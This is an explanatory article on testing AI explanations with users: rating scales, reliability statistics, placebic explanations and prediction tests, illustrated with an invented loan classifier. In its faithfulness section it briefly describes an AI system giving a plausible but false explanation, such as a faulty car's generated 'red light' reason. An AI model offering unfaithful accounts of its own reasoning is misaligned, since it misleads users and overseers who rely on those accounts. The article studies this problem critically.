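# Testing AI explanations on users with questionnaires, restatement tasks, comparative tests and simulated inputs

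## What it means to test an explanation on users

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Many of the most accurate systems are black boxes. A neural network, for example, computes its output through a great many small numerical steps, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it produced a particular output. An explanation method produces something people can read more easily. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". Explanations can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the system as a whole.

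Under that definition, an explanation's quality depends partly on its readers. A developer can measure how long an explanation takes to compute without involving users, but has to test it on loan officers to find out whether they understand it.

Explanations come in many forms. A feature list gives the parts of the input that counted for or against the output, often with a weight for each. For a film review that a program has labelled negative, the list might include the words "tedious" and "overlong". A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If a screening system puts a patient in its high-risk group, the counterfactual might state that the patient would have been in the low-risk group if their blood pressure had been 15 points lower. A language model can also write a rationale in ordinary sentences. If a user asks whether "a man is performing"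 follows from "a man is playing guitar on stage", the model may answer yes and add that playing guitar on a stage is a way of performing. This rationale is more text from the same model, so it may not describe the computation that led to the "yes", even though it sounds right.

### Four meanings of a good explanation

People who call an explanation good may mean that users like it, that users understand the system better after reading it, that users make better decisions with it, or that it is true of the system. Researchers measure these unevenly. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 77 user studies and found that 46 measured trust in the system, 31 understanding of it, 22 satisfaction with the explanation and 20 performance on a task. (Their search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which probably inflates the two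 largest figures.)

Liking is the easiest to measure, since one question is enough. Understanding takes more work to measure because it depends on the user's mental model, which is their idea of how the system works and what it will do. In *A Survey of Explainable AI*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) list some abilities that show a user has a good mental model, including predicting the system's behaviour on new inputs and spotting cases where it is likely to do badly.

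*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between set options, and found that most of the benefit of explained AI advice came from the advice. People who got advice with an explanation did better than people who got no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who got the advice alone by only 0.09. When Haag left out the studies at high risk of bias, the gain over advice alone fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Feature lists did slightly better than advice alone (0.11) and counterfactuals did not (−0.02), but the difference between the types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

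In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the system's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Gomes and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a fault that makes it stop whenever it rains. A second model, trained on users' reactions to explanations, generates the explanation that the car stopped for a red light. Passengers prefer this explanation to the true one because they expect cars to stop at red lights.

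Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users are more inclined to believe answers with sensible-looking highlights, so their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. Asking users directly whether an explanation is faithful doesn't help either, because people who could judge that would already understand the system and would not need the explanation.

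Nauta and colleagues point out that an explanation may look absurd because the explanation method failed or because the model relies on something absurd. In the second case the explanation is accurate, and a user who gives it a low rating is in effect rating the model.

Plausibility and faithfulness may still tend to go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compares the two for rationales that language models wrote on two datasets. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored plausibility. The faithfulness score came from activation patching, which swaps values inside a model between runs to see which of them drive the output. The two scores rose together, but the sample was small and no human readers did the scoring. Even a strong correlation across models would not help a user judge whether a single rationale is true.

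How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on the use. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness as necessary in most cases but allows an exception for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Faithfulness matters much more when a judge reads a risk score and its explanation before sentencing. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, since the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning.

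### Four strategies, one of them ambiguous

In their survey, Gomes and colleagues propose a discipline they call explanation engineering, a six-stage process that starts with deciding who needs an explanation and ends with evaluating the result. For the last stage, they give a table with one line on each "operationalization strategy", a way of turning a design goal into something a developer can measure.

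In questionnaires, users rate explanations, perhaps on a Likert scale, where they rate how much they agree with a set of statements and the evaluator combines the ratings into one score. In task reflection, users explain in their own words how the system works. Comparative testing involves showing different groups of users explanations from two or more methods. Simulated experiments consist of trying different inputs and judging the explanations by "expected outputs". A fifth method, automatic telemetry collection, logs figures such as response time without asking users anything. Gomes and colleagues refer readers to work by Robert Hoffman and colleagues for more measures.

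The line about expected outputs doesn't specify whose expectations it means, and they could be the user's or the designer's. If they are the user's, the evaluator runs a prediction test by showing the user an input and an explanation, asking what the system will output, and comparing the answer with the actual output. The designer can instead run a known-answer test, which means building a case where the right explanation is known beforehand and checking whether the explanation method finds it. Nauta and colleagues describe a common version called the controlled synthetic data check. The designer creates data that should force a model to reason in a particular way, confirms that the model has learned to do so (near-perfect accuracy is a good sign), and then looks for that reasoning in the explanation.

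The survey's wording could describe either a known-answer test or a prediction test. Its one-line description mentions no users, which favours the known-answer test. But its advice on mental models includes checking whether users can predict behaviour on new inputs, which amounts to a prediction test. A prediction test measures what a user has understood, while a known-answer test measures whether the explanation is faithful, so a method could do well on one and badly on the other.

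### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

A developer also has to decide who takes part. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations by the people and the task. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it enough for lay people, who are easier to find and cheaper to recruit. A functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants and instead measures a proxy for quality, such as how short the explanation is.

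Their paper lists the prediction test under the human-grounded heading as "forward simulation". Participants have to predict the model's output, even when it is wrong. If the model mistakes a husky for a wolf, the right answer is "wolf".

| Strategy | What happens | What it can measure | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Users rate statements about the explanation | Liking; how well users feel they understand | Intended users or lay people |
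| Task reflection | Users describe how the system works | Understanding | Intended users or lay people |
| Comparative test | Different groups get different explanation methods | Liking, understanding or decisions, depending on the measure | Intended users or lay people |
| Chosen inputs: prediction test | Users say what the system will output | Understanding | Usually lay people, on a simplified task |
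| Chosen inputs: known-answer test | The designer compares the explanation with the right one | Faithfulness | Nobody, in the basic version |

A comparative test is a study design, so it still has to compare results on one of the other measures or a count of correct decisions. Faithfulness appears only in the bottom row.

Evaluations without people are quick, and some researchers prefer them on principle. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users already expect over methods that reflect the model more closely. This seems a good reason not to treat people's approval as evidence of faithfulness, but a much weaker reason not to test whether people understand, which no calculation on the model can settle. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluations without people most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type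 of model or explanation is understandable, though they also accept them for methods too immature to test on anyone and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

### How often developers test on people

Papers that introduce an explanation method do not often test it on users, though the exact share depends heavily on which papers one counts. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 such papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts, so only about one paper in twenty had a study with experts. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative testing of other kinds became somewhat more common over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

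Moshkovitz and colleagues counted 617 explainability papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 11% included a user study and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. A language model coded the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of 25 spot checks. The two reviews cover different conferences and select papers differently, so together they are not good evidence of a fall from 22% to 11%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project of their own. Only four (11.8%) had run a user study, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

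Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest share of explainable AI papers that test on people, 0.7%, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the previous decade, of which 253 had terms for human testing in the title or abstract and 128 had actually tested on people. The figure is almost certainly too low, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for "user study", the most common term. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. That would be about 3% of the 18,254 papers, though the two searches drew on different pools. At the other extreme, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, cite an earlier review of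 62 studies in which only 41% lacked a user evaluation.

Many user studies of explanations exist, but reviews have found problems with many of them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) collects 97 papers with user studies from five years of nine conferences. In the review by Kim and colleagues, which covers papers up to November 2023, 36 of 73 papers tested the real task with its intended users. The rest used lay people, with a simplified task or an application that had no real users. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they reviewed lacked a comparison with a baseline, or with placebo explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with human testing, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many of the evaluations amounted to a yes-or-no question about whether participants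 found the method explainable.

### An invented example: the loan classifier

Suppose a bank has a classifier that uses five facts from a loan application: yearly income, existing debt, years in the current job, payments missed in the past two years, and the amount requested. It outputs "approve" or "decline", and loan officers decide whether to follow it. The bank's developers have to choose between two explanation methods they have built. This example and its figures are invented.

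One applicant earns $42,000, owes $9,000, has spent three years in the same job, has missed two payments and asks for $15,000. The classifier's output is "decline". Method A produces a feature list, in which negative numbers count towards declining:

- missed payments: −0.45
- existing debt: −0.30
- income: +0.15
- amount requested: −0.10
- years in job: +0.05

Method B produces a counterfactual: "The output would have been 'approve' if existing debt had been $6,500 instead of $9,000, with everything else the same."

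Both explanations could be faithful. An officer who reads A learns that missed payments weighed most in this case, but not how much anything would have to change to reverse the output. An officer who reads B learns one change that would have been enough to reverse it, but nothing about missed payments. The next applicant has the same income, job history and request, but owes only $5,000 and has missed three payments. The officer who read A may well expect "decline", while the officer who read B may well expect "approve".

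## Building, scoring and checking a rating questionnaire

The bank in the loan example could begin by asking its officers to rate the two explanation methods. A single question, such as "How good was this explanation, from 1 to 5?", is quick, but officers will understand "good" in different ways, and one careless answer determines an officer's whole score. A Likert scale spreads the rating over several statements. The quality it is meant to measure, such as satisfaction, is called the construct. Validity is how well the ratings measure that construct, and reliability is how consistent they are across statements, raters or repeated use.

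### From a construct to a list of statements

*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) is a useful example because it gives figures for nearly every step of making a scale. The scale is meant to rate a whole exchange with a system, such as one in which a loan applicant asks why the bank turned her down, then what would help next time, then how the bank calculated her risk. Its construct is how well such an exchange meets a person's needs for explanation.

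The definition determines which statements belong in the scale. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) points out that users do not always want a complete explanation. A loan officer with a long queue may prefer a short one, so a statement about completeness suits a scale of thoroughness better than a scale of satisfaction.

The next step is to assemble the statements, which researchers call items. Wijekoon and colleagues took 33 items from four existing instruments and wrote seven of their own about interaction. They then deleted or merged overlapping items, which reduced the total from 40 to 32.

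Experts then judge the items. In a method that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, each expert marks an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio for the item is

CVR = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

where n is the number of experts who chose "essential" and N is the size of the panel. The ratio is 1 if everyone chose it, 0 if half did and −1 if nobody did. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, used it on their Italian translation of a ten-item scale. They had 15 experts and a cut-off of 0.49, so an item needed 12 votes (0.60), because 11 would give only 0.47. They dropped one item, which stated that most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations. It scored 0.08, meaning that only about half the panel thought it necessary.

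Wijekoon and colleagues used a simpler index, the share of experts who rated an item somewhat or extremely relevant. Their 13 experts, ten from universities and three from industry, looked at three example systems before rating the items. The researchers lowered the usual cut-off of 0.78 to 0.75, which added four items that ten of the 13 experts had rated relevant and brought the total to 18. The average index was 0.88, a little under the usual target of 0.90, and the experts were unanimous on only four items. With the usual cut-off, the scale would have had 14 items and an average of 0.92. The difference is small, but all 13 experts were specialists in explainable AI, and users might have chosen other items.

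### Piloting the items

The pilot had 238 participants. Some played a student using a chatbot that recommends courses, and others played a welfare applicant using a council's website. Within each group, some people saw a good version of the system and the rest saw a deliberately worse one, whose explanations were less varied and less suited to the user.

A pilot shows whether each item belongs with the others. The item-total correlation measures whether people who rate one item highly also tend to have high totals. All 18 items had correlations between 0.62 and 0.85, above the minimum of 0.50 that the researchers had set, so the researchers kept every item. They also checked the correlations between pairs of items, where a value above 0.80 suggests that the two items are redundant and a value below 0.20 suggests that they are barely related.

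Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group is a factor, and an item's loading is how closely it follows its factor. An exploratory analysis looks for the groups, while a confirmatory analysis tests a grouping chosen in advance. In the XEQ pilot, one factor dominated. Wijekoon and colleagues also divided the items into learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, and recommend a separate score for each. The loadings for these four groups were high enough, but the researchers ran both analyses on the same people and did not report whether four factors fitted the ratings better than one. The total score therefore has better support than the four part-scores.

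Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, carried out this step more thoroughly. Their scale measures how well people feel they understand a model's inputs, such as "debt" or "credit score", before anyone has built an explanation from them. After interviews with six experts, two small focus groups and an 89-person pilot, they recruited 1,440 people, who each rated three of nine inputs drawn from medicine, lending and hiring. They used half of the sample to find the scale's factor structure and the other half to test it, and found that two factors fitted much better than one.

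To check reliability over time, Wijekoon and colleagues brought back 35 participants after four weeks. The participants' old and new scores correlated at 0.76, so the scores were reasonably stable.

They also tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than deliberately bad ones. Out of a possible 90 points, the good versions averaged 71 and the bad versions 58. They report this as a difference of 1.76 standard deviations, which looks too large. With a gap that size, a simple classifier should be able to use someone's ratings to identify which version they saw about 81% of the time, but theirs was right 63% of the time. In any case, a developer usually has to choose between two serious attempts at an explanation, which will differ less than these versions did.

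The last step is to compare the scale with other measures. Scores on a new satisfaction scale should rise with scores on an established one. Wijekoon and colleagues skipped this comparison because they knew of no other scale for whole experiences and had already borrowed items from the closest existing one. It is also worth comparing ratings with a test of what users know, since people can misjudge their own understanding.

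### Calculating a score and an alpha

Cronbach's alpha is the most common measure of whether the items in a scale are consistent with each other. For a scale of k items, the formula is

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the totals)

Variance measures how much ratings differ between people. If the items are unrelated, the variance of people's totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the totals spread out much more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as the minimum.

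In this invented example, five loan officers rate Method A, the feature list, on four items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Officer | I understand how the classifier works | Enough detail | Useful for my work | Shows how accurate the classifier is | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
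| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Variance | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 16 |

A total of 18 means little without the number of items, so researchers often convert totals to a range from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (total − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

With four items, the total can range from 4 to 20. Officer 1's total of 18 rescales to (18 − 4) ÷ 16 = 0.875, and the average total of 13 rescales to 0.56.

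The item variances add up to 4.8, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4.8/16) = 4/3 × 0.7 = 0.93. This is high, but another five officers could easily give a very different value. The XEQ pilot, with 238 people and 18 items, gave 0.96.

### Why a high alpha does not show validity

The officers' alpha of 0.93 means that those who rated one of the four items higher tended to rate the others higher too. Alpha would also be 0.93 if all five had misunderstood the classifier and given the same ratings. An officer who reads a counterfactual about debt might wrongly conclude that missed payments don't matter, and still agree strongly with every item because the explanation seemed clear.

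Items can also correlate with each other while measuring the wrong construct. One factor in the Feature Understandability Scale has three items: whether the input should be used for the prediction, whether it is important, and whether "it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". For numerical inputs, this factor had a reliability of 0.87 on McDonald's omega, which is similar to alpha but allows some items to count more than others. But someone who understands how a lender uses postcodes and considers it unfair would get a low score for understanding. Rossberg and colleagues had themselves rejected a focus group's suggestion to cover fairness because they considered it unrelated to understanding.

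Alpha also rises with the number of items. For k items with similar variances and an average correlation of r between them, alpha is about kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). The XEQ figure of 0.96 implies an average correlation of about 0.55, and four items with that correlation would have an alpha of only 0.83. The easiest way to raise alpha is to repeat a statement in slightly different words, but this lengthens the scale without covering more of the construct.

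### The main scales and the evidence for them

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale comes from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so a high score is a report of a feeling. The scale has eight items, each rated from 1 to 5. Users rate whether they understand from the explanation how the system works, and whether the explanation

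- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful for their goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust it and when not to.

The same researchers wrote a Goodness Checklist with content very similar to the Satisfaction Scale. Users fill in the scale after working with the system, whereas researchers use the checklist to assess the explanation on its own. These researchers should not be the people who built it. The checklist has seven questions with yes-or-no answers, which Hein and colleagues consider too coarse for comparing designs because transparency is a matter of degree.

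The evidence for the Satisfaction Scale is weaker than its popularity suggests. Thirty-five practitioners at a research meeting judged a nine-item draft. Hoffman and colleagues counted both "useful" and "essential" votes in favour of an item, which is more lenient than Lawshe's method, but the average content validity ratios for different professional groups were only 0.43 to 0.60, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. They report an alpha of 0.86 without stating whose ratings it came from. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad human-written explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30. But eight items worth at most 5 points each can't total more than 40, so the 42.75 is either wrong or from a different version of the scale. Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that the scale was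 valid seems premature.

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed the System Causability Scale for measuring how well an explanation gives a user causal understanding. They adapted it from the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that designers have used since the 1980s to rate products quickly. Users of the causability scale rate ten items, such as whether the data contained all the relevant causal factors, whether they could change the level of detail, whether they needed support, and whether the explanations were consistent and timely. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. To illustrate the scoring, one doctor rated a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease and gave it 43 points, or 0.86. This example is not evidence that the scale is reliable or valid. Work on the Italian version has since involved 15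 experts and interviews with five students, but Attanasio and Mortezapour note that its reliability over time still needs testing.

The scoring has caused some confusion. The lowest possible total is 10, so dividing by 50 gives a lowest possible score of 0.2, but *APOLLO* (2024), which presents a tool that warns users about phishing emails, describes the result as between 0 and 1. With the formula for normalised scores, the doctor's 0.86 becomes 0.825. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as the average causability score, but Holzinger and colleagues give 68 out of 100 as the average for the usability scale, which has different items and starts at 0. A usability score of 68 corresponds to an average rating of 3.72 out of 5, which would be 0.74 on the causability scale.

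Hoffman and colleagues also assembled the Trust Scale for Explainable AI. Its eight items cover confidence in the system, predictability, reliability, safety, speed, wariness, whether the system outperforms a novice, and whether the user likes using it for decisions. Most are adapted from a scale for drivers learning to use cruise control. People should answer only after using the system for a while, and preferably more than once. Hoffman and colleagues did not test the scale but inferred its quality from its overlap with older ones. Other researchers later ran factor analyses on it and found good psychometric quality after removing one item. One item could still be worded better, because it combines the claim that the tool is very reliable with the claim that it is correct "all the time", and a sensible user may agree with only one of these.

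| Instrument | Who answers | Items | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness Checklist | Researchers who did not build the explanation | 7, yes or no | Content drawn from the literature on explanation |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Users, after using the system | 8 or 7 | 35 practitioners judged the items; 8 people rated good and bad explanations |
| System Causability Scale | Users | 10 (Italian version 9) | One doctor's ratings; for the Italian version, 15 experts and 5 students |
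| Trust Scale for Explainable AI | Users with some experience of the system | 8 (7 after later analysis) | Factor analysis by later researchers |
| XEQ | Users, after a whole exchange | 18 | 13 experts; 238 pilot participants, 35 of them retested |
| Feature Understandability Scale | Target users, before the model exists | 8 for numerical inputs, 9 for categories | 1,440 people in English-speaking countries |

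Of these, XEQ and the Feature Understandability Scale have the most supporting evidence. The bank could use XEQ if its officers can question the classifier at length, but several of the questionnaire's items make little sense for a single feature list.

### Averaging ratings and agreeing with everything

Likert scale ratings are ordinal, meaning the answers have an order but the distances between them are unknown. Holzinger and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their own scale. The step from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" may be bigger or smaller than the step from "neutral" to "agree", but an average treats all the steps as equal.

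This can change which method scores higher. Suppose four officers all give Method A a 4, while Method B gets 5, 5, 5 and 2. B has the higher average, 4.25 against 4. But if the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is only half as big as the others, a 5 should count as 4.5, and B's average falls to 3.875, below A's.

The case for averaging is that averages are easy to read, and a total over many items is much less sensitive to the size of any one step between answers. Averaging is reasonable for a clear difference on a scale with many items, but much less so for a small difference on a single item. A developer can check the result by looking at the full distribution of answers and repeating the analysis with a method that uses only their order. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) used a rank-based test of this kind in a study of 20 people. Rossberg and colleagues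 used polychoric correlations, which treat each answer as a rough reading of an opinion that varies continuously.

Agreement bias is the tendency of some people to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In the Satisfaction Scale and the System Causability Scale, agreeing with an item always raises the explanation's score. A user who ticks "agree" for every item without reading anything gives an average of 4, or a normalised score of 0.75. Habitual agreement also raises alpha, because it makes the items look consistent.

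The standard remedy is to word half the items the other way round and reverse their scores, so that a 4 becomes a 2. A user who always ticks "agree" then averages 3, the neutral point. The System Usability Scale alternates favourable and unfavourable items this way, but Holzinger and colleagues did not keep this feature. Hoffman and colleagues' draft had one reversed item about irrelevant details, which they removed because many of the practitioners found it confusing.

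Reversed items also complicate the factor analysis. Researchers who tested a widely used older trust scale with both kinds of item got acceptable results only when they treated trust and distrust as two factors and removed two items. They took this as evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, but the wording could also produce two factors if some people miss the reversal. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, found a correlation of −0.6 between the trust and distrust parts of a German version. Neither part was very reliable, which weakens correlations, so the true correlation may be closer to the −1 expected if trust and distrust were opposites.

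Some remedies avoid reversed items. Instead of asking people whether they agree that an explanation has enough detail, a questionnaire can offer answers from "far too little" to "far too much". Attention checks catch some careless answers. Rossberg and colleagues told participants to select "neutral" at one point and discarded 19 ratings in the first half of their sample when people didn't. Wijekoon and colleagues excluded seven people who answered in a pattern or far too quickly. These checks don't catch people who read every item and agree out of politeness.

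### How items drift between studies

Five years after the original, Hoffman and the same colleagues published a revised account, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), with a seven-item Satisfaction Scale. The revision drops the item about when to trust the system, although the text still lists trustworthiness among the qualities the scale covers. The first item now uses "I know" instead of "I understand".

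Other researchers have also changed the questionnaire. Newen and colleagues translated the eight-item version into German for 196 people. In the wording they report, the last item is about how trustworthy the system is, which is closer to the Goodness Checklist than to the original. A user could know that a system is fairly trustworthy overall without knowing when to trust it. Abarca and colleagues kept eight items but changed "my goals" to "the intended goals", so a user could agree even if the explanation served the designer's purpose and not their own. Alpha was 0.75 for the German version and 0.74 for Abarca and colleagues' version, but these similar figures do not show that the two versions measure the same thing.

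The oddest case is *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), which had 15 people play a loan-approval game. It prints the seven items of the 2023 version word for word, including the placeholder for the system's name, but presents them as adapted from "COP-12". This appears to be a framework by Nauta and colleagues that lists twelve properties of explanations, including correctness and completeness. Because of this label, someone collecting results on the Satisfaction Scale could miss the study, or a reader could mistake its satisfaction ratings for evidence of correctness. The response scale has five points in the main text but seven in the appendix, so the best-rated explanations' average of 4.15 could mean "agree" or barely more than "neutral". Participants who got no explanation also have an average rating, 2.81, and it is unclear what they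 were rating.

These changes make scores from different papers hard to compare. A total of 28 is a normalised score of 0.75 on the newer seven-item version and 0.625 on the older eight-item version. Averaging the items doesn't solve this. If a user gives seven items a 4 and the trust item a 2, the average is 4 on the seven-item version and 3.75 on the eight-item version. Anyone pooling scores from both versions could mistake this gap for a difference between explanation methods.

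Comparing groups within one study is safer than comparing across studies, because both groups answer the same items. To allow comparisons across studies, researchers need to publish the exact wording, language, response options and scoring, and preferably each person's rating of each item. With those ratings, later readers can recalculate the older scores on seven items, without the trust item, though this won't correct for differences in wording.

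## What users' ratings miss

Researchers give the same people a questionnaire and a test to find out whether ratings depend on what users have learned. If the bank's officers rate an explanation method highly and can also predict what the classifier will do with the next applicant, their ratings may partly reflect understanding. In most studies that made this comparison, ratings correlated weakly or not at all with test results.

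### Explanations with nothing in them

One way to check whether ratings measure learning is to give some people explanations that can't teach them anything. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues called such empty reasons "placebic", and found that people will accept them as excuses if the inconvenience is small. If placebic explanations of an AI system get the same ratings as informative ones, the ratings can't be measuring what people have learned.

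Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran this check using Social Security, the US public pension. People can start claiming it at any age from 62 to 70, and those who wait get larger monthly payments but for fewer years. The 189 participants were given the current age, lifespan and basic benefit of made-up people, single or married, and were asked to choose the claiming ages that would bring the highest total payout. The correct answers came from an online calculator.

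Participants, in three groups of 63, practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each one. One group got no further help. For the other two, an AI agent added either a placebic explanation or an "actionable" one, which gave a reason that people could apply to later cases. The researchers wrote both kinds. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

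| Group | Explanation for someone with a long lifespan (paraphrased) | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | Filing at 70 pays this person the most in the long run | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | This person will live long, so should file later to get larger monthly payments | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the group given actionable explanations came about half a year closer to the best age than the group given placebic ones, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Its error was also lower than that of the group given no explanations, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The actionable group earned larger bonuses than both other groups. The placebic group and the group without explanations performed equally well, within the half-year margin that the researchers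 allowed.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with several statements. Satisfaction with the agent differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between the placebic and actionable groups, and the researchers could rule out a difference of half a point or more. A developer with only these ratings would have concluded that the two kinds of explanation were equally good.

This result is narrow because two of the three statements about the agent were about enjoying it. On three other statements, about whether the explanations had helped, the actionable group's ratings were 0.30 standard deviations higher, but the sample was too small to show whether the difference was real. With better questions, the ratings might therefore have distinguished the better explanations. The researchers also had not expected that placebic explanations would make people no more satisfied with the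 practice section than no explanation did.

Ratings followed people's own success more closely than the kind of explanation they got. Participants with higher test error tended to be less satisfied with the practice section (correlation −0.39) and to find the explanations less helpful (−0.32). They had seen their error and bonus after every test scenario, before they filled in the survey, so some may simply have been pleased with their scores. A developer can reduce this problem by collecting ratings before telling people their results.

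The same team had already run a similar experiment with chess, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They taught online participants two attacking tactics through puzzles. In a placebic explanation, participants read that the recommended move was the most advantageous, which they already knew, while in an actionable one they read that it used a pawn to attack the king and rook at once. Participants found the two kinds about equally satisfying but played better after the actionable ones.

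Shymanski and colleagues review other studies of placebic explanations, which have had mixed results. In a small study of an app that recommends healthy food, placebic explanations increased trust as much as real ones did. In another study, people were much more likely to agree with an AI classifier when it gave a placebic explanation than when it gave none. But people shown meaningful heatmaps for an image classifier differed clearly in confidence from people shown meaningless ones. People may spot an empty explanation more easily when they can compare it with a picture.

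### How predictable a system feels

Satisfaction is a broad feeling, and there is no strong reason to expect it to match how well people do on a test of prediction. It would be fairer to ask people how well they think they can predict the system and then test whether they can. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) built a questionnaire for this purpose in *Perceived System Predictability*. They reduced 60 candidate items to six with the help of six experts, interviews with 25 people and a first study.

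Two of the items cover whether the system behaves predictably and whether the user can tell which responses it is likely to give. Two cover the user's experience, namely whether the user has seen enough responses to predict the system and whether the user knows what to expect from past responses. The last two cover whether the user can tell the reasons for the system's decisions and whether its behaviour has a consistent pattern. Users answer on a seven-point scale with every point labelled, and the score is the average of their answers.

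In the first study, 200 people saw one of five versions of a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. People had no expectations about which class an orange triangle belongs to, so they had to rely on what they had seen. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and in whether the system always put the same shape in the same class. Ratings differed between the versions as intended, and the version accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. Answers to the questionnaire's items were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.96).

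The second study, with another 200 people, used a real but simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. It makes systematic mistakes, for example with negation, and labeled "Wasn't good..." positive. Participants saw 20 examples, half of them mislabeled, and then predicted the labels for new sentences. Six groups of 25 saw the program with different explanations or none, and some of them could also try their own sentences. Two more groups of 25 got no explanations and saw versions with random noise added to the word scores.

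Explanations affected how predictable the program felt, but not how well people predicted it. People rated the program as more predictable when they saw heatmaps, which colour the important words, than when they saw bar charts of the same information. Schuff and colleagues say they can't tell whether the heatmaps raised the ratings or the bar charts lowered them. Random noise, by contrast, made people's predictions clearly worse but did not significantly change how predictable the program felt.

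Strangely, people noticed a chart's design but not that the program had become partly random. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, which gave them an illusion of understanding the program. If they are right, the bank should be especially careful with its loan officers' ratings, because officers have firm opinions about who should get a loan. An officer could find the classifier predictable mainly because she knows what she would have decided.

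The correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that also accounted for trust, time spent and several other factors. Other things being equal, people who found the program more predictable predicted it somewhat better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. People who found the program predictable also tended to trust it (a correlation of 0.56), so the two effects may have cancelled out in the simple correlation.

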